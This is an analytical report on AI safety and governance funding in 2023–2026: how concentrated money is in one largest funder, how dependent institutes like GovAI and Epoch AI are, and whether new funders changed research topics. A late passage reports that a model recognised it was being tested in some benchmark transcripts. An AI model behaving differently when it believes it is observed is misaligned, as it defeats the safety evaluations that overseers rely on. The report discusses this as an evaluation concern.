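| Manifund, BlueDot Impact and Jan Beckers's fund | – | $1.5M committed | $6M paid | $29M forecast |
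| Company grant funds | $20M committed | $12.9M committed | $5M committed | $6M committed |
| Public grants to outside researchers | $11M committed | $10M committed | $58M committed | $58M committed |
| Humanity AI, one year of its pledge | – | – | $100M committed | $100M committed |
| British institute's whole budget | $125M committed | – | $88M committed | $80M committed |

Only one cell is marked "paid", because few funders publish their payments. The amount paid can be much smaller than the amount approved. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and had paid out nearly $200 million.

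### The same three funds

For 2024, McAleese counted $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, $13.2 million from SFF and $4 million from LTFF, for a total of $80.8 million. The largest funder's share is 63.6 ÷ 80.8, or 79%, up from 57% in 2023. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 78.7² + 16.3² + 5.0², or about 6,500, up from 4,700. Total funding hardly changed, as Open Philanthropy gave about $18 million more than in 2023 and SFF gave about $17 million less.

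SFF's own figures show its giving rising rather than falling, from $33 million in 2023 to $41 million in 2024. They come from a chart on its homepage, which the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reproduces. Those totals cover all of SFF's causes, but McAleese found only $19.86 million in SFF grants across all causes in 2024, less than half as much. He may have counted only the main round. If SFF's totals replace his, the largest funder's share rises from 55% to 59%, less than half the rise his figures give.

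McAleese's figure for the largest funder is also too low. Coefficient Giving later reported committing $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, more than two and a half times what he found. With both funders' own figures, the 2024 share is 168 ÷ (168 + 41 + 4), which is 79% again. No matching figure exists for 2023, but if McAleese missed the same proportion of Open Philanthropy's grants that year, the 2023 share would have been about 77%. The share may therefore have been high in both years and barely changed.

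McAleese's full list for 2024 also includes the US National Science Foundation, the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, OpenAI's grants, the Future of Life Institute and some small donors. Including them brings the total to $111.2 million and the largest funder's share to 57%, which happens to equal the three-fund share for 2023. The wider count for 2023, which included company funds, academic grants and small donors, gave a share of 41%. That count contained $20 million that two company programmes had only just announced, most of which McAleese counted again in 2024. Without that money, the 2023 share is 49%, still lower than in 2024.

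### Thirteen funders in 2025 and 2026

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists thirteen funders. Their giving totals $566 million for 2025, and Coefficient Giving's $409 million is 72% of that. For 2026 the total is $1,852 million, and Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is 54% of it. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) falls from about 5,400 in 2025 to about 3,300 in 2026, which is equivalent to going from 1.8 equal-sized funders to 3.

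These results are not directly comparable with McAleese's series. He searched the grants databases for AI safety grants, while the $409 million is the total for two of Coefficient Giving's funds. Combining the two would make the largest funder's giving appear to grow more than sixfold in a year, from $63.6 million to $409 million, whereas Coefficient Giving's own figures for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding roughly doubled, from $168 million to $351 million.

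One of the two funds, which totaled $85 million in 2025, covers global catastrophic risks in general. Leaving it out lowers the 2025 share to 67%. The yearly totals can also change. Over two weeks in September 2026, that fund's 2025 total fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because Coefficient Giving had re-dated or reclassified some grants.

The three-fund test no longer works well on the later figures, because the money that might have balanced Coefficient Giving's went to organisations outside the original three. Coefficient Giving, SFF and LTFF (or its successor) gave $445 million between them in 2025, 92% of it from Coefficient Giving. That share would be 94% for 2026.

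### Where the fall in 2026 comes from

Among funders that were already active, the largest funder's share barely changed. Eight of the thirteen funders have a figure above zero in both years, and the largest funder's share of their total falls only from 72% to 70%. If the $29 million of SFF's 2026 total that came from Dustin Moskovitz is counted as the largest funder's money, the share stays at 72%.

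The whole fall comes from the five others, which add $416 million in 2026. An estimated $250 million of this comes from the OpenAI Foundation. By 1 November, the Foundation had not published a list of the AI resilience grants it was finalising in June, and AI safety researchers had no way to apply to it. Without the Foundation, the largest funder's share in 2026 would be 62%.

Astralis supplies another $100 million. It had raised and deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months, so its blank entry for 2025 omits grants it made that year. If it deployed $20 million of that in 2025, the largest funder's share that year was 70%, and the share has since fallen slightly less than it appears.

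The $1 billion figure is also uncertain. Its source describes money for catastrophic risks generally, although Coefficient Giving's president separately expected more than $1 billion for AI safety work. By mid-October, Coefficient Giving's public lists showed $287 million in grants for 2026. Three large awards missing from those lists, including the $160 million for Resolution, bring the traceable amount to about $527 million. If Coefficient Giving ended the year at $700 million and all other funders met their forecasts, its share would be 45%.

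Coefficient Giving also invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, and by default it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. It expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. A tally of grants should leave them out, but it is unclear whether the $1 billion includes them.

Some of the thirteen funders depend on one another. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, received a $25.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving in 2025 and now makes its own grants. LTFF's gift to Lightcone Commons and the Tactical Opportunities Fund's grants through Manifund are also counted twice. Correcting for these overlaps and for Moskovitz's gifts moves the 2026 share by only two or three percentage points. Influence is harder to correct for. Coefficient Giving offers to connect donors with Longview and the Tactical Opportunities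 Fund, though it describes both as independent of it.

A shared financial risk could matter much more. Chen asked AI safety strategists how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value within two years, and one answered that it was "not that low". Chen suspects that Moskovitz's and Tallinn's fortunes would fall along with the OpenAI Foundation's. Counting Coefficient Giving, the Foundation, SFF and Lightcone Commons as a single source for that reason gives it 73% of the 2026 total and raises the HHI from 3,300 to about 5,600, slightly above the 2025 figure. Nobody outside Good Ventures knows how much of its wealth is in AI companies, so this is closer to a worst case than to an estimate.

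### Widening the denominator

Adding other kinds of money lowers the largest funder's share, but by very different amounts.

| Money added | 2025 total | Largest funder's share | 2026 total | Largest funder's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The thirteen funders | $566M | 72% | $1,852M | 54% |
| Plus public grants | $624M | 66% | $1,910M | 52% |
| Plus company grant funds | $629M | 65% | $1,916M | 52% |
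| Plus the traditional foundations | $729M | 56% | $2,016M | 49.6% |
| Plus work inside companies and government institutes | $836M | 49% | $2,115M | 47% |

The public grants come to $58 million a year. Britain's AI Security Institute provides about $23 million, and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme about $20 million if its budget lasts four years. The European tender and the Horizon Europe call on explainable AI add perhaps $8 million, and Canada's institute at most $7 million. The US government has resumed funding through AI Forge, a programme run by the NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its awards are about $1.5 million each, but the table omits it because it has no published total. Nearly all of this public money is for technical research.

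Company grant funds account for very little of the money in the table. The 2025 figure is the AI Safety Fund's second round, and the 2026 figure combines $1 million from OpenAI for policy research with $5 million from Mercor for safety research. The table excludes NVIDIA's promise of computing power worth $250 million over five years, for British research on the safety of AI agents, because it isn't cash.

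TNW reported that Anthropic had committed $150 million to place 1,000 fellows inside non-profits. If a looser definition of company giving included that commitment, the largest funder's share for 2026 would fall below half once company giving was counted, though the fellows are not there to study AI governance.

The largest funder supplies most of the money in 2026 unless the traditional foundations' whole pledge is counted. About 40% of the Humanity AI grants that can be sorted by purpose were for research. If only that proportion of the pledge is counted, or $39 million a year, the largest funder's share is still 51%. Whether it has a majority therefore depends on whether the total should include other work, such as library events and arts projects.

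For 2025, the answer changes only at the last step, which adds about $75 million for the British and American institutes' own work and $32 million for company safety teams. The $32 million is McAleese's estimate for 2023 and is surely out of date. Companies' actual spending on safety could easily be several times that, which would reduce the share to well below half in both years.

The largest funder's share falls between 2025 and 2026 in every row. It drops 18 percentage points among the thirteen funders but only 2 in the widest count, partly because most of the amounts added in that count are the same in both years.

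### Governance research alone

The largest funder's share of governance funding alone can be estimated for 2025, but only from a very incomplete list of grants. The largest funder gave $11.5 million to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and about $3 million to GovAI in February. In June it gave GovAI another $2.8 million, according to Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025). These grants total about $17.3 million. SFF recommended $7.1 million for think tanks and policy research groups that year. The largest funder accounts for 71% of the combined total, close to its share of AI safety funding as a whole.

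Spreading the IAPS grant over its two years lowers the largest funder's share to 62%. Also counting the $5 million in research grants traceable to the MacArthur Foundation lowers it to about 49%. But SFF's figure covers sixteen organisations and the largest funder's covers only two, so a full list would probably raise the share again. The true share could easily be 15 points higher or lower.

### The missing money of 2024

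In its October 2025 essay, Coefficient Giving estimated that climate philanthropy was about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety and security, which implies that AI safety received $450–750 million in 2024. McAleese's total for 2024 is $111 million, even though it includes some public and company money.

Several omissions from his count are easy to find:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| McAleese's total for 2024 | $111M |
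| The largest funder's own figure, less what he counted | $104M |
| SFF's own figure, less what he counted | $28M |
| Longview, which more than doubled its AI giving to reach $60M in 2025 | up to $30M |
| The Tactical Opportunities Fund, 2023 and 2024 together | about $7M |
| Corrected total | up to $280M |

This correction is generous, since some of SFF's money went to other causes, but it still leaves at least $170 million unexplained. Some of that may be the largest funder's own governance grants, if its $168 million excludes them. Neither tally has a 2024 figure for Macroscopic. Private gifts may also explain part of the gap, because Coefficient Giving was advising more than 20 donors on AI safety by October 2025 and its public database generally omits their grants. The comparison with climate philanthropy may also have been rough. If the total was $280 million, climate philanthropy was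 32 to 54 times as large, rather than 20.

At Coefficient Giving's lowest implied total, $450 million, the largest funder's share in 2024 was 37% if all the unexplained money came from other donors and 75% if all of it came from the largest funder. In the same essay, Coefficient Giving described its share as "concentrated", which fits the higher figure better, but it gave no percentage.

The thirteen-funder tally probably also misses a good deal of funding. If philanthropists gave $450–750 million in 2024, the tally's total of $566 million for 2025 would mean that giving grew little, or even fell, in a year when the largest funder roughly doubled its AI safety commitments.

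A wider database, Manifund's Trace, may eventually settle this. It launched in August 2026, and by November it covered $3.5 billion in AI safety funding from more than 800 funders, going back to 2007. According to *Announcing Trace*, it includes rough estimates, marked as such, for funders that publish no totals. Manifund warns that AI did most of the sorting by cause and may have made mistakes. Trace is therefore better for finding funders that other tallies missed than for calculating a precise share.

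### Critics' totals

People who think the AI safety movement has too much influence have made their own counts of its funding. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, published a map in October 2026 that attributes about $2.03 billion of $2.88 billion, or roughly 70%, to the largest funder. That is close to the 72% for 2025, but the two figures are not directly comparable because her total combines grants from past years with projections for 2026. Including projections means that a funder's announced plans can raise its share before it has made the grants.

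*You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), published in Fortune, describes earlier work by Weiss-Blatt that traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried. Her work identified Open Philanthropy as by far the largest. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that the field was "more fragmented and less sinister" than that. Weiss-Blatt's map includes hundreds of separate groups, which share language but do not necessarily coordinate. Adelstein has a point about control, but his reply does not refute her claim about the money, because a field with hundreds of recipients can still depend on one donor.

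A report by the Bull Moose Project gave much higher figures. It claimed that donors around Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion, according to a New York Post story quoted in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post that calls the story deceptive. The $5.9 billion is well above the total Trace has found from more than 800 AI safety funders in almost two decades, so it very likely includes giving to other causes.

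### How much recipients depend on the largest funder

The largest funder's share of funding across the field can fall while individual institutes depend on it as much as before. The table compares what five organisations received from this funder with their other known grants and gifts. Most of the percentages are upper limits because they leave out small donations, contracts and fees.

| Organisation | Up to 2023 | After 2023 |
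|---|---|---|
| GovAI | About 80% of money from three funders, to July 2022 | About 88% of money from two funders in 2025 |
| Epoch AI | 99% of listed gifts, 2022–2023 | 95% of listed gifts, 2024–2026 |
| IAPS | No figure | Around 90% of money from two funders |
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | No figure | About 85% of money from two funders |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | $102M in three awards, share unknown | No figure |

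By July 2022 GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, more than $600,000 from SFF and more than $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. Most of Open Philanthropy's funding was a two-year grant of $2,537,600, intended partly to train people for the field. In 2025 the largest funder gave GovAI at least $5.8 million, and SFF recommended $756,000, mostly as a matching pledge.

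The share is lower when measured against GovAI's total income, which was $5.7 million in 2024 according to Longterm Wiki, an automatically compiled database that needs checking. Good Ventures records a grant of $2.5 million for GovAI that year, and Open Philanthropy (2024) added $400,000 over two years in November. Together, the two grants equal about half of that income, so GovAI may be close to the limit that many grantees set on any one funder's share. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says that its research team grew from 11 people to 17 during the year.

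Epoch AI has the clearest records because it lists every contribution of $70,000 or more. In 2022 and 2023 the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, gave $9.07 million of the $9.17 million listed. Its share dropped to 86% in 2025, when Epoch AI received $600,000 from Tallinn, $400,000 from Likith Govindaiah and several smaller gifts. (Schmidt Sciences also contributed, but the list gives no amount.) Coefficient Giving's share for 2026 rose back to 98% after it gave $22.7 million in October, because its giving grew faster than that of the new donors.

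That October payment is almost exactly a third of the $68 million over three years that Coefficient Giving had announced for Epoch, so it looks like the first annual instalment. A tally of commitments would count the whole $68 million in 2026, three times what Epoch lists. Sources can also date the same grant differently. Open Philanthropy lists a $4,132,488 grant as "General Support (2025)", while Epoch dates it to April 2024.

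The figures for IAPS and RAND are rougher. The largest funder's grant to IAPS is worth $5.75 million a year, and SFF recommended roughly $0.6 million for IAPS in 2025. RAND's centre received $6 million from the largest funder sometime after July 2024, and SFF recommended about $1 million for it in 2025. RAND as a whole has large government contracts and would survive the loss of any philanthropist, though its AI policy researchers might still lose their jobs.

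CSET had about $24 million of the largest funder's money to spend in 2023, but its last award in the published records was made in August 2021 and covered three years. Unless the funder has renewed its support, CSET may now depend on it less than any other organisation in the table because the grant has run out.

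## Whether new funders changed the questions researchers pursue

It is mostly true that funders now ask for a wider range of research. There is little evidence that researchers now publish a wider range, and nobody has properly tested whether the change in what funders ask for caused a change in what researchers publish. People who say that new money changed the field's questions may mean any of these three claims.

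### What each funder asks for

The table compares the largest funder with six newer ones. "Named" means the funder has listed the subject in a call, a tender, or a published programme or guidance. "Paid" means it has funded at least one project on the subject without listing it. A dash means no public sign of either. The table does not reflect amounts, so a small award counts as much as a $10 million call.

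| Subject | Coefficient Giving | Britain's AI Security Institute | EU's AI Office and rights agency | Tallinn and SFF | Astralis | OpenAI and its Foundation | Humanity AI and its members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power and chips | Named | – | – | Named | Named | – | – |
| Model evaluation | Named | Paid | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Liability and other law | Named | – | Named | Named | – | – | – |
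| International agreements | Named | – | – | Paid | Named | – | Paid |
| Labour and the economy | Named in 2026 | Paid | – | – | – | Named | Named |
| Rights and democracy | – | Paid | Named | Named | – | – | Named |
| Security | Named | Named | Named | Named | – | Named | Named |

Adding Schmidt Sciences, the US National Science Foundation, Horizon Europe and the AI Safety Fund would change little, because they mostly fund technical research.

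Model evaluation and security have attracted the most new funders, with all six supporting evaluation and five asking for research on security. Coefficient Giving had already asked for both, so the newcomers mainly gave researchers in these subjects more places to apply. The same is true of computing power, liability and international agreements. Some funders listed under the same subject also want different work. Humanity AI wants evaluations designed around communities that developers have overlooked, while the EU's AI Office wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

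Rights and democracy is the only subject in the table that the largest funder leaves out. Three of the new funders have named it, but much of this money isn't new, because several of Humanity AI's members were already funding such work by 2023.

Labour and the economy is a better example of a topic that funders added. Coefficient Giving's governance RFP did not list it, but OpenAI, the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic and Humanity AI have since promised money for it. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, also included economic policy in a separate call in 2026, so the wider range of topics is partly due to its own expansion.

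The new funders have also left gaps. Coefficient Giving listed antitrust in its RFP, but none of the others has, although the British institute once suggested a study of how market structure affects risk. Since the RFP closed in January 2026, no call has been aimed at specialists in AI and competition law. Among the new funders, only Jaan Tallinn has asked for work on compulsory off-switches or on making AI companies liable for harm, and only Astralis has run a call about middle powers.

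Most of the new funders are too recent to explain what researchers published up to the end of 2025. Humanity AI made its first pooled grants in May 2026, the winners of OpenAI's policy grants will report in 2027, and Astralis was still taking applications in October 2026.

### What researchers publish

Nobody appears to have published a good study of whether researchers' questions changed. Such a study would sort a large set of AI governance publications by subject and compare the years before and after the new funders arrived. Existing counts cover either technical safety research or a much broader academic literature.

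*The state of global AI safety research*, a report from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), found that safety research was growing fast but was still a tiny part of all AI research, and that American universities and companies led it. That growth doesn't show that researchers were pursuing a wider range of questions. ETO is a data project at CSET, the Georgetown think tank, so the largest funder may have paid for some of the measurement as well as some of the research.

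The most detailed history is *A genealogy of AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong that covers 323 events between 2005 and June 2026. Its author also searched the preprint server arXiv for papers on 23 subjects. Because one paper can match several searches, the author also ran a combined search that counted each safety paper once. The table compares that total with the counts for interpretability and for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's judgements of their answers.

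| Year | All safety papers, counted once | Interpretability | RLHF and related methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 | 69 | 25 |
| 2022 | 427 | 81 | 43 |
| 2023 | 890 | 125 | 275 |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 257 | 1,010 |
| 2025 | 3,813 | 657 | 1,777 |

Between 2021 and 2025, the total number of papers grew about elevenfold, while papers on interpretability grew nearly tenfold and those on RLHF 71-fold. RLHF grew the most because companies adopted it as a standard way to train commercial models, so many of those papers have little to do with safety. Dividing a subject's count by the total doesn't give its share, because the subject searches also catch papers that the combined search leaves out. The author also warns that new terms appear in paper titles only after the work has begun, and that the searches became broader as the project went on.

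These counts are even less informative about governance. The author concludes that governance money ran ahead of governance papers, but think tanks often publish reports and policy briefs on their own websites, which a search of arXiv misses. The post also records 82 non-funding events from 2024 to mid-2026, 26 of them about governance. Many of the 26 are summits, laws and company commitments, which show that governance became a bigger public issue but not what researchers studied.

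The post's figures for governance funding need a correction. They start at $0.4 million for 2018 and reach $18.4 million for 2023, which the author presents as a 46-fold increase and an explosion after ChatGPT. Along the way, the total for 2021 was $3.6 million, and it nearly tripled to $10.3 million the next year. But Open Philanthropy awarded CSET $46.9 million in 2021 alone, so the series must leave those grants out. Adding them raises the 2021 figure to about $50 million, which means funding fell steeply between 2021 and 2023. Even in the uncorrected series, funding grew by a larger percentage in 2022, which was nearly over when ChatGPT launched, than in 2023.

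University research has a very different focus. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025) analysed publications in Web of Science, a large index of academic work, and mapped how their keywords were connected. The central keywords were education, ethics and ChatGPT, and privacy was another major theme. This literature probably depends less on safety funders, because universities pay many of the researchers. If it counts as AI governance research, the field was studying far more than catastrophic risk before most of the new funders had made a grant. But we would need a similar map from before 2023 to tell whether the main themes had changed.

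A field can also become more varied without any researcher changing subject. Suppose researchers published 100 papers in 2023, 60 on security, 20 on law and 20 on labour. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, calculated by subject instead of by funder, would be 4,400. If they published 300 papers in 2026, 150 on security and 75 on each of the others, the index would drop to 3,750. The established researchers could all have kept to their old subjects while newcomers wrote the extra papers. Critics who want lawmakers to hear about more than catastrophe would welcome the added variety, but it would not mean that new money had freed anyone from the largest funder's agenda.

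### Fellowships and leaders' priorities

A change in research direction can show up in training programmes before it appears in publications. In December 2026, Garg listed the projects and mentors at four AI safety fellowships (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and sorted them by theme in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*. Garg treats each project as a bet by senior researchers on what the next generation should learn.

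Sorting a round of fellowship projects by subject helps show which subjects mentors are willing to supervise, but it is only a partial guide to governance research. Fellowships favour work that a beginner can finish in a few months, so they suit experiments on models better than studies of treaty law. Identifying a trend would also require sorting an earlier round in the same way.

The fellowships are not independent of the largest funder either. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* lists MATS among the programmes the funder has paid for, and says that training in subjects such as the governance of computing power may be relatively neglected. In summer 2024, MATS expanded to include at least four governance mentors and offered research tracks in policy, technical governance and the governance of computing power. This modestly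 widened the range of subjects, but it would be a mistake to credit the change to new donors, because the largest funder supports the programme and favours that direction.

A February 2026 survey gives some idea of what the field's leaders want. The organisers of that year's Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting of people who work on threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees where the community should put more or less effort. Of the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, 43 wanted more work on the risk of a person or group using AI to seize lasting power. The average rating for this work was +0.78 on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Work on the risk of AI systems taking control averaged −0.14, mainly because people who expected advanced AI later wanted less of it.

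The organisers also asked people to choose up to three of 14 kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. People most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and US-China relations. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth.

These answers suggest that leaders wanted a different mix from the one most new grant programmes pay for. They are weak evidence about the wider field, because the organisers invited people who already took existential risk seriously, and some of the most popular memos written for the summit argued for the same shift. Respondents may also have understood the question differently, some dividing a fixed budget and others asking for growth in every area. The survey also measured what leaders thought researchers should do, which can differ a lot from what researchers do.

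### What else changed after 2022

Even if researchers' questions had clearly become more varied, at least five other events could explain it.

The timing of changes in AI safety and governance research fits the release of ChatGPT much better than the arrival of new funding. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it became one of the central keywords in academic work on AI governance. The number of safety papers more than doubled in 2023, before most new funders had paid researchers anything. The AI Safety Fund, for example, made its first $4 million of grants in November 2024.

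At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework with risk thresholds, and 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop common thresholds for severe risks. Researchers then had the obvious question of where to set those thresholds, and they could have pursued it with money from any funder.

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models followed a year later. The AI Office needed evidence to enforce them, so the law created both research questions and contracts to answer them. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* found relatively little research on the AI systems that the law regulates, but the paper was published only six months after the law came into force.

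Changes in American politics gave researchers working on federal rules for AI companies good reason to turn to state law or national security, whoever funded them. California's governor vetoed a demanding AI safety bill in September 2024. In January 2025 the Trump administration repealed President Biden's executive order on AI, and later that year California passed a milder law focused on transparency.

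Faster progress in AI makes cyber-attacks a more pressing subject for governments, companies and independent researchers. In April 2026, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a test set by Britain's AI Security Institute, a 32-step simulated attack on a computer network. GPT-5.5 did the same that month.

These events could also have changed the questions by bringing in new funding, so the two explanations are not always separate. Governments set up institutes partly because of ChatGPT, and the institutes then paid people to evaluate models. That money changed the researchers' questions only if they would not have moved to evaluation without it.

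New public money probably helped work on evaluations grow, but it did not start that work. ARC Evals began in 2022 and Apollo Research in 2023, while the genealogy records no grants for evaluations before 2024. It records about $96.7 million by 2025, of which the largest funder provided only $1.5 million. About two thirds of the $96.7 million consists of whole budgets for the Canadian, Australian and American institutes, so much of it never became grants, and the total is weaker evidence of the effect of funding than it first appears.

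Interpretability seems to be a counterexample, since it grew quickly with only about $1 million in recorded grants, but the grant record is incomplete. It contains 79 grants across the whole field since 2005, while Coefficient Giving made more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025 alone. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also pay their own interpretability researchers. The estimate that there were 37 times as many interpretability papers as the money would predict is therefore not believable.

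Braun (2026) argued in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that incentives from jobs and funding discourage ambitious safety research. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that he would have liked examples, and that one ambitious subject, interpretability, had probably harmed the field by drawing people away from better work. If Shlegeris is right, many researchers pursued an ambitious subject despite the incentives Braun describes.

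### How one could test the effect of funding

The most direct test would compare groups that gained an independent funder with similar groups that did not, such as applicants who were shortlisted but rejected. Britain's AI Security Institute turned down 62 projects that had reached the last stage of its Systemic Safety Grants, and 41 that it had shortlisted for the Alignment Project.

A researcher could sort each applicant's publications from the three years before the decision and the three years after it. The effect of the grant is the change among the winners minus the change among the others:

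effect = (winners after − winners before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose 10% of grant winners' papers and 10% of non-winners' papers were originally on the subjects a new funder wanted. After three years, the share is 40% among winners and 25% among non-winners. The winners' share rose by 30 percentage points and the non-winners' by 15, so the grant accounts for the other 15 points. ChatGPT, new laws and faster AI progress affected both groups, so subtracting the non-winners' increase removes most of the influence of these developments.

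The test would probably underestimate a funder's total effect. Some applicants OpenAI rejected for its policy grants may have pursued their ideas anyway, and their work would look like part of the general trend even though OpenAI's call had prompted it. Rejected applicants can also find money elsewhere, and the grant winners may have been better researchers from the start.

The collapse of the FTX Future Fund offers a cleaner comparison, because its grantees lost their funder for reasons that had nothing to do with their research. If groups that lost FTX money moved towards Open Philanthropy's preferred subjects and otherwise similar groups did not, that would be fairly strong evidence that funders influence which questions researchers pursue. But the two funders had similar interests, so the groups may have had little to change.

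Either study would need to link grants to their recipients, and recipients to their publications. The genealogy links funders only to subjects, but Manifund's Trace database could supply much of the missing information. The public institutes would have to share their lists of rejected applicants in confidence.

### Three questions and their funders

**How can middle powers make AI safer?** The Astralis Foundation comes closest to having started a question of its own, since no other funder in the table had built a funding call around this one. But the idea existed before Astralis funded work on it. Astralis took the term "middle powers" partly from an article in *Foreign Affairs*, and its examples include the EU's AI Act, Britain's early AI safety institute and a research agenda that Singapore helped scientists from several countries agree on. Any research Astralis pays for will appear in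 2027 at the earliest.

**How should governments handle AI as a matter of national security?** People in defence had long been interested in AI, but Open Philanthropy was the first major AI governance funder to pay for a large think tank on the subject, CSET. Later, Tallinn's fund supported RAND's technology and security centre, the MacArthur Foundation paid for the AI Now Institute's work on national security, and OpenAI paid the Institute for Security and Technology to define warning signs of runaway self-improvement. These later funders also broadened the research. AI Now comes from a tradition much more concerned with the power of technology companies, so its work may challenge the earlier think tanks' assumptions.

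No funder in the table has issued a call for research on whether money from AI fortunes affects research on AI companies, although the answer matters more each year. Medical researchers have studied for decades whether drug companies' money affects trial results, and someone could study AI policy in the same way by comparing recommendations from institutes with different sources of income. The closest thing so far is Chen's informal questioning of about five people, which covered the field's exposure to a crash in AI companies' value. A proper study would be cheap, but nearly every funder who might pay for it owns shares in AI companies, gets money from someone who does, or supports the institutes the study would examine. A traditional foundation would be the most natural sponsor.

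### The same people or the same evidence

New funders may support work on the same questions as existing funders because they rely on the same small group of experts. A newly rich donor needs someone to judge proposals, and few people have done that work. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* says there are too few grantmakers and that they are in a unique position to shape strategy for the whole field. Many of the available experts, including at least one of Astralis's advisers, have worked at institutes supported by the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, or trained in its programmes. They could recommend subjects that it also likes without taking instructions from it.

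Applicants adapt as well. Coefficient Giving's RFP said that familiarity with the outlook behind its AI grants would probably improve an applicant's chances, though Coefficient Giving was open to disagreement and even to funding arguments that a policy would be unwise. A sensible researcher would read about that outlook before applying, and might well use the same framing when applying to the next funder.

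The other explanation is that the newcomers looked at the evidence and reached the same conclusions. If models can carry out serious cyber-attacks, a regulator in Brussels and a philanthropist in California both have reason to study the danger. Both also have reason to study whether safety tests are reliable. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, Anthropic found before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 that the model recognised it was being tested in 16–26% of benchmark transcripts, but in under 1% of real use. Anyone who relies on such tests, whoever advises them, should want to know whether models behave differently when they recognise a test.

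Comparing funders who saw the same evidence but used different advisers is the best way to separate the two explanations. On cyber-attacks, governments in Britain, the United States and the EU reached similar priorities despite very different politics, which suggests that the evidence mattered more than a shared circle of experts. The traditional foundations also watched AI improve quickly, yet they gave most of their attention to work, schools, culture and democracy. Evidence about what AI can do therefore doesn't settle which of its effects deserve research money. Funders also have to judge whose problems are most urgent, and their choice of advisers probably makes a large difference to that judgment.

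A shortage of suitable projects could produce the same pattern. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, posting as lukeprog, wrote that his governance team had spent years looking for right-of-centre AI policy projects and regularly recommended them to other donors. He thought the bottleneck was "available opportunities that look high-impact from an AI GCR [global catastrophic risk] perspective". If good projects are scarce, a new donor may fund the same few groups because there are few others. But Muehlhauser's team counted only projects that looked promising for reducing catastrophic risk, so a funder with other priorities could find many more among the same conservative think tanks.
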